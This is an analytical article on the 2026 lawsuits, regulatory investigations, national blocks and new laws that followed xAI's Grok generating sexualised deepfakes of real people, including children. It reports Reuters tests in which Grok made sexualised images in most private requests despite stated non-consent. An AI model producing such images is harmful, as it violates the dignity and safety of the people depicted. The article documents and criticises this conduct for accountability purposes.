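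| Date | What happened | Effect on the tool |
|---|---|---|
| 24 December 2025 | xAI opens image editing to all X users | Anyone on X can have Grok alter a photograph |
| 8 January 2026 | xAI limits the feature on X to paying subscribers | Fewer fakes, but still many |
| 8 January | The European Commission orders X to keep its documents about Grok | None directly |
| 10–11 January | Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok | People there lose access until the company promises safeguards |
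| 12 January | Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opens an investigation | None directly |
| 14 January | California's attorney general opens an investigation | None directly |
| 15 January | xAI announces limits on pictures of real people | Stricter limits in some countries than in others |
| 23 January | A South Carolina woman files the first class action | No court order so far |
| 26 January | The European Commission opens formal proceedings | None directly |
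| 1 August | Minnesota's ban on nudification tools takes effect | xAI risks fines in the state |
| 23 November | Oregon and Virginia sue | No court order so far |
| 2 December | The EU's ban on nudification apps begins to apply | Too early to tell |

After 8 January, Grok told non-subscribers who asked for such pictures that they could pay to unlock the feature. The complaint argues that xAI was now charging for something it had offered for free, and that requests "did not slow down". But the complaint's own figures suggest that output fell. The New York Times estimate of 1.8 million images in nine days comes to about 8,300 an hour, while researchers put the rate on 9 January at 1,500 an hour, which would still be 36,000 a day. The two estimates may have counted different things, but that probably doesn't explain the whole drop of around 80%.

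The second change went further. xAI said that Grok's account on X would no longer edit photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing, and that it would block users from generating such images in places where they were illegal. According to the complaint, this limited the fakes in the United Kingdom but did nothing to stop them in the United States.

Later that month, Reuters reporters tested Grok by uploading clothed photographs of themselves and one another. Grok's public account was producing fewer fakes by then, but in private conversations the chatbot made sexualised images in response to 29 of 43 requests, even though the reporters often said the person didn't consent. Rival chatbots refused such requests.

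By November xAI was describing its protections more broadly. *Elon Musk's SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (Silverman, 2026) quotes a spokesperson saying that the protections "are designed to refuse any request" for explicit images of minors or real people. This promise is stronger than January's, which left some countries with weaker limits, but it describes only what the protections are meant to do, not how often they work.

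### A class that anyone in a picture can join

The woman who filed the first class action had posted a clothed photograph of herself on 2 January and found Grok's altered version the next day. She reported it to X several times a day, and X took it down on the third day. She missed about five hours of unpaid work.

Her proposed class includes everyone in the United States whom Grok depicted in a sexualised or revealing fake without consent, whether or not they have an X account. One of her claims relies on a Californian law that entitles people to $750 or their actual losses, whichever is higher, when a company uses their likeness commercially without permission. If 100,000 people won that claim, xAI would owe them at least $75 million.

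Hendrix (2026), in *Breaking Down a Class Action Lawsuit Filed Over Grok 'Undressing' Controversy*, counts eleven legal claims, including negligence, defamation and public nuisance. The most relevant to development is that Grok is a defective product. The complaint says xAI should have:

- filtered sexual and abusive material out of its training data;
- hired outside experts to attack the safeguards before release;
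- blocked requests for such pictures;
- checked finished images before Grok posted them.

It also quotes xAI's published instructions for Grok, which set "no restrictions on adult sexual content" unless other instructions said otherwise.

These arguments concern earlier stages of development than those in most lawsuits by non-users. If a jury decided that Grok was defective because of how xAI had trained and tested it, other developers would have reason to review their own training data. But xAI could settle by improving its filters, which would still help the people Grok might depict.

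In May 2026 xAI asked the court to make the plaintiffs use their real names (Curley, 2026, *Musk's XAI Opposes Anonymity In Deepfake Suit*). This would have linked each plaintiff's name in public records to the fake sexual picture she was suing over, and probably drawn the attention of Musk's supporters. The judge refused on 30 July, finding the plaintiffs' fears of harm and retaliation reasonable (Kim, 2026, *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*). If he had granted the request, the case could have ended without a decision on whether Grok was defective, because a class action needs at least one person willing to be its named plaintiff.

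### The attempt to move the case to Texas

Since November 2024, X's terms have required users who sue it to do so in the northern Texas court district. KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* notes that the district doesn't include Bastrop, the Texas town where X has its headquarters. Eric Goldman, a law professor, told KQED that the company was "judge shopping", or looking for judges more likely to favour it.

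By then there were four plaintiffs, three of them X users. xAI argued that each of the three had twice clicked "Got it" on notices of new terms and had kept using X. The plaintiffs' lawyers replied that xAI had produced no screenshot of the sign-up pages the three had seen and had revised its terms during the lawsuit. One of the three had joined in 2009, when X was still Twitter and its terms did not bind users to later changes.

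The fourth plaintiff says that her father used Grok to make sexual images of her as a child. She learned of his arrest in February 2026. Nobody alleges that she used X, and her father did not share the images there. The original class covered only fakes that Grok had both created and disseminated, so the definition may need to be broadened to include people in her position. xAI asked the judge, P. Casey Pitts, to pause the lawsuit during related criminal proceedings.

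Pitts refused in late September to pause or transfer the case, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. The lawsuit therefore continues in San José, but nobody has yet had to prove that xAI did anything wrong.

Other judges have disagreed about whether these terms bind even users. In August, another judge in the same Californian district kept a separate privacy suit there. PPC Land quotes her finding that the plaintiff, who had a Grok account, "lacked reasonably conspicuous notice" of the clause about Texas. Goldman's *Catching Up on X's TOS Formation Cases* (2026) describes a similar result in October for a Grok subscriber. But that same month, a New York judge sent a case to Texas partly because the plaintiff had clicked "Got it". Goldman doubts that "Got it" means a person has accepted a contract.

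The dispute is more complicated when the person pictured has an X account. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in New York over explicit images that she says Grok made of her. xAI countersued her in Texas, claiming that she broke X's terms by suing in New York. St. Clair told Fortune (2026) that the terms don't apply because her claim is about images of her, not her own use of X. In July, Mealey's *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images* (2026) reported that a New York judge had refused to delay sending a woman's suit over such images to Texas. The suit appears to be St. Clair's.

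St. Clair's argument is better in principle. A stranger can ask Grok for a fake picture of a woman who left X years ago as easily as one of a woman who still posts there, so whether a woman has an account has little to do with the harm. But judges who treat this as a contract question look at which terms she accepted. Asking Grok to delete a picture could also count as using it, which could make the terms apply even to someone without an account.

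### The lawsuits over children

The law firm Lieff Cabraser filed a separate class action for minors on 16 March 2026. Its summary in *Mark P. Chalos Featured on FOX13 Memphis* (2026) says that xAI profited from sexual images of real children in part by licensing its technology to other companies' apps. If so, restricting Grok on X would not have been enough to stop these images, because people could still use the same model through those apps. Lieff Cabraser later added two plaintiffs and named a second developer, Stability AI, as a defendant.

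In a third proposed class action, the plaintiff alleges that xAI used Grok's abusive outputs to train it again, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*. Proving this would require internal records that only xAI has. If the allegation is true, a filter would be an incomplete remedy, because the material would already have influenced the model.

xAI's view is that the fault lies with the people who make the requests. In January Musk wrote that anyone using Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, and in July the company sued a South Carolina user, as Gizmodo reported. Such users clearly deserve blame, but a company that can put all of it on them has little reason to redesign its product. Suing them one at a time is also a poor way to deal with thousands of requests an hour.

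### Minnesota makes the toolmaker responsible

On 7 May 2026, Minnesota took a different approach and enacted a ban on technology that generates fake nude images of real people. Legislators had voted 197 to 1 for it. The law applies to the companies that provide such tools, so the state doesn't have to find each person who typed a request. TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026) reports fines of $500,000 each. A SuperGrok subscription costs $30 a month, so one fine would equal the revenue from nearly 17,000 monthly payments.

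xAI sued the state on 27 July, five days before the law took effect, claiming that it violated free speech. The court refused to block the law temporarily on 31 July, in a ruling that the Minnesota Attorney General's Office described in *Judge denies X.AI's attempt to stop Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026). Judge Donovan Frank then refused to suspend it for the rest of the case on 4 September. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026) quotes two of his reasons. xAI had waited almost three months to sue, which suggested that it didn't expect serious harm, and the public interest tipped "steeply in favor of the State".

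Frank has not decided whether the law is constitutional, and xAI has a serious argument that it is not. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) has no sympathy for nudification apps but criticises the law for not being narrowly tailored, which American courts often require of laws that restrict speech. The federal Justice Department also supported xAI, according to Raw Story's *Elon Musk suffers setback in crusade to take on law* (2026). A final ruling for xAI could overturn the law while other states are considering whether to copy it. Until then, Minnesota can fine companies that violate it, MPR News (2026) reports.

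### From takedowns to design rules

Before the Grok episode, American federal law dealt mainly with what happens after somebody makes a fake. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish sexual deepfakes of people without their consent and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The DEFIANCE Act, which the Senate passed unanimously in January 2026, would let victims sue. Both acts help people once they know a picture exists, but neither requires developers to make their models refuse particular requests.

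The EU added a ban on nudification apps to its AI Act through the Digital Omnibus, which also postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026 and also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. During the negotiations, the European Parliament wanted to exempt systems with effective safety measures against such images. The exemption makes sense because almost any capable image generator could produce a fake nude if its developer let it, so a ban on the capability itself would cover nearly all of them. A rule about safeguards instead makes the developer test for misuse before release.

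A company that breaks one of the AI Act's prohibitions risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The fine could cost much more than removing the feature. The threat of a fine also protects people who never complain, including those who don't know that someone has made a picture of them. But they still depend on regulators to test the tools and to act when the safeguards fail.

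### Two states sue on consumers' behalf

By late January, 37 state attorneys general had signed a letter demanding that xAI act. Oregon and Virginia sued on 23 November. *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes* (Stanciuc, 2026) calls these the first state lawsuits against SpaceX over the images. *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images* (Barmann, 2026) points out that they came ten months after the uproar.

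As Silverman explains, Oregon's case relies on a law against unfair trade practices. The state says the companies misrepresented Grok's safety and hid known risks. This law is an awkward fit for non-users, since a woman whose picture a stranger altered may never have read anything the company wrote about safety. Oregon also calls the companies' practices "unconscionable", which fits her situation better. An attorney general can seek court orders without finding a victim willing to appear in public, and X's terms don't determine where a state may sue.

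### How the mechanisms compared

| Mechanism | First formal step | Can it compel documents? | Can it bind xAI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulators | 8 January | Yes | Yes, after an investigation |
| National blocks | 10 January | No | It can remove Grok from a country |
| State attorneys general | 14 January | Yes | Yes, through a court or a settlement |
| Class action | 23 January | Yes, once discovery begins | Yes, through a court or a settlement |
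| New laws | 7 May, in Minnesota | That depends on who enforces them | Yes |

Blocking Grok was the quickest way for a government to impose a real penalty on its maker, because Indonesia and Malaysia didn't have to prove anything in court first. But the blocks were crude, because people who used Grok for schoolwork lost access along with those who abused it, and users elsewhere could still make fakes of Indonesians.

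No union or collecting society represented the women in the pictures, who had nothing in common except that strangers had chosen them. They had no ombudsperson with authority over xAI, and X has no equivalent of Meta's Oversight Board. There is no sign that xAI consulted likely targets before it opened the feature to everyone. A group that supports victims of image abuse would probably have identified the problem in one conversation, and the spicy videos of August 2025 were already a warning. The European Commission's proceedings partly concern whether X properly assessed the risks before introducing Grok's features in the EU.

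### What the dates can prove

The class action can't have caused the restrictions of 8 and 15 January, because the plaintiff's lawyers filed it on 23 January. Fear of a lawsuit may still have contributed, since by the first week of January any lawyer at xAI could have predicted that some of the people in the pictures would sue.

Bad publicity doesn't fully explain the change either, because xAI kept spicy mode after getting bad publicity in August 2025. In January the number of pictures grew far larger, and governments began threatening the company at almost the same time. American politicians from Musk's side of politics, including Senator Ted Cruz, were also calling for guardrails. The order of events can't show which of these pressures mattered most, or whether xAI would have acted on any one of them alone.

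The differences between countries are better evidence. xAI applied its strictest limits where such images were illegal. If it had been responding only to embarrassment, it would have had little reason to treat British and American users differently. So the law, or the threat of enforcement, probably influenced at least the second restriction. But British ministers were also threatening X at the time, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the law from the effect of their threats.

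xAI's motive for the paywall is harder to determine. The paywall reduced the number of fakes and made the people requesting them easier to trace, but it also gave those people a reason to subscribe. Two days before it was introduced, X's head of product had celebrated record engagement, according to *Asking Grok to delete fake nudes may force victims to sue*. Internal messages from that week could show whether xAI meant to limit the abuse or to charge for it. The European Commission has ordered X to preserve its documents about Grok, and the plaintiffs in San José can request xAI's documents in discovery.
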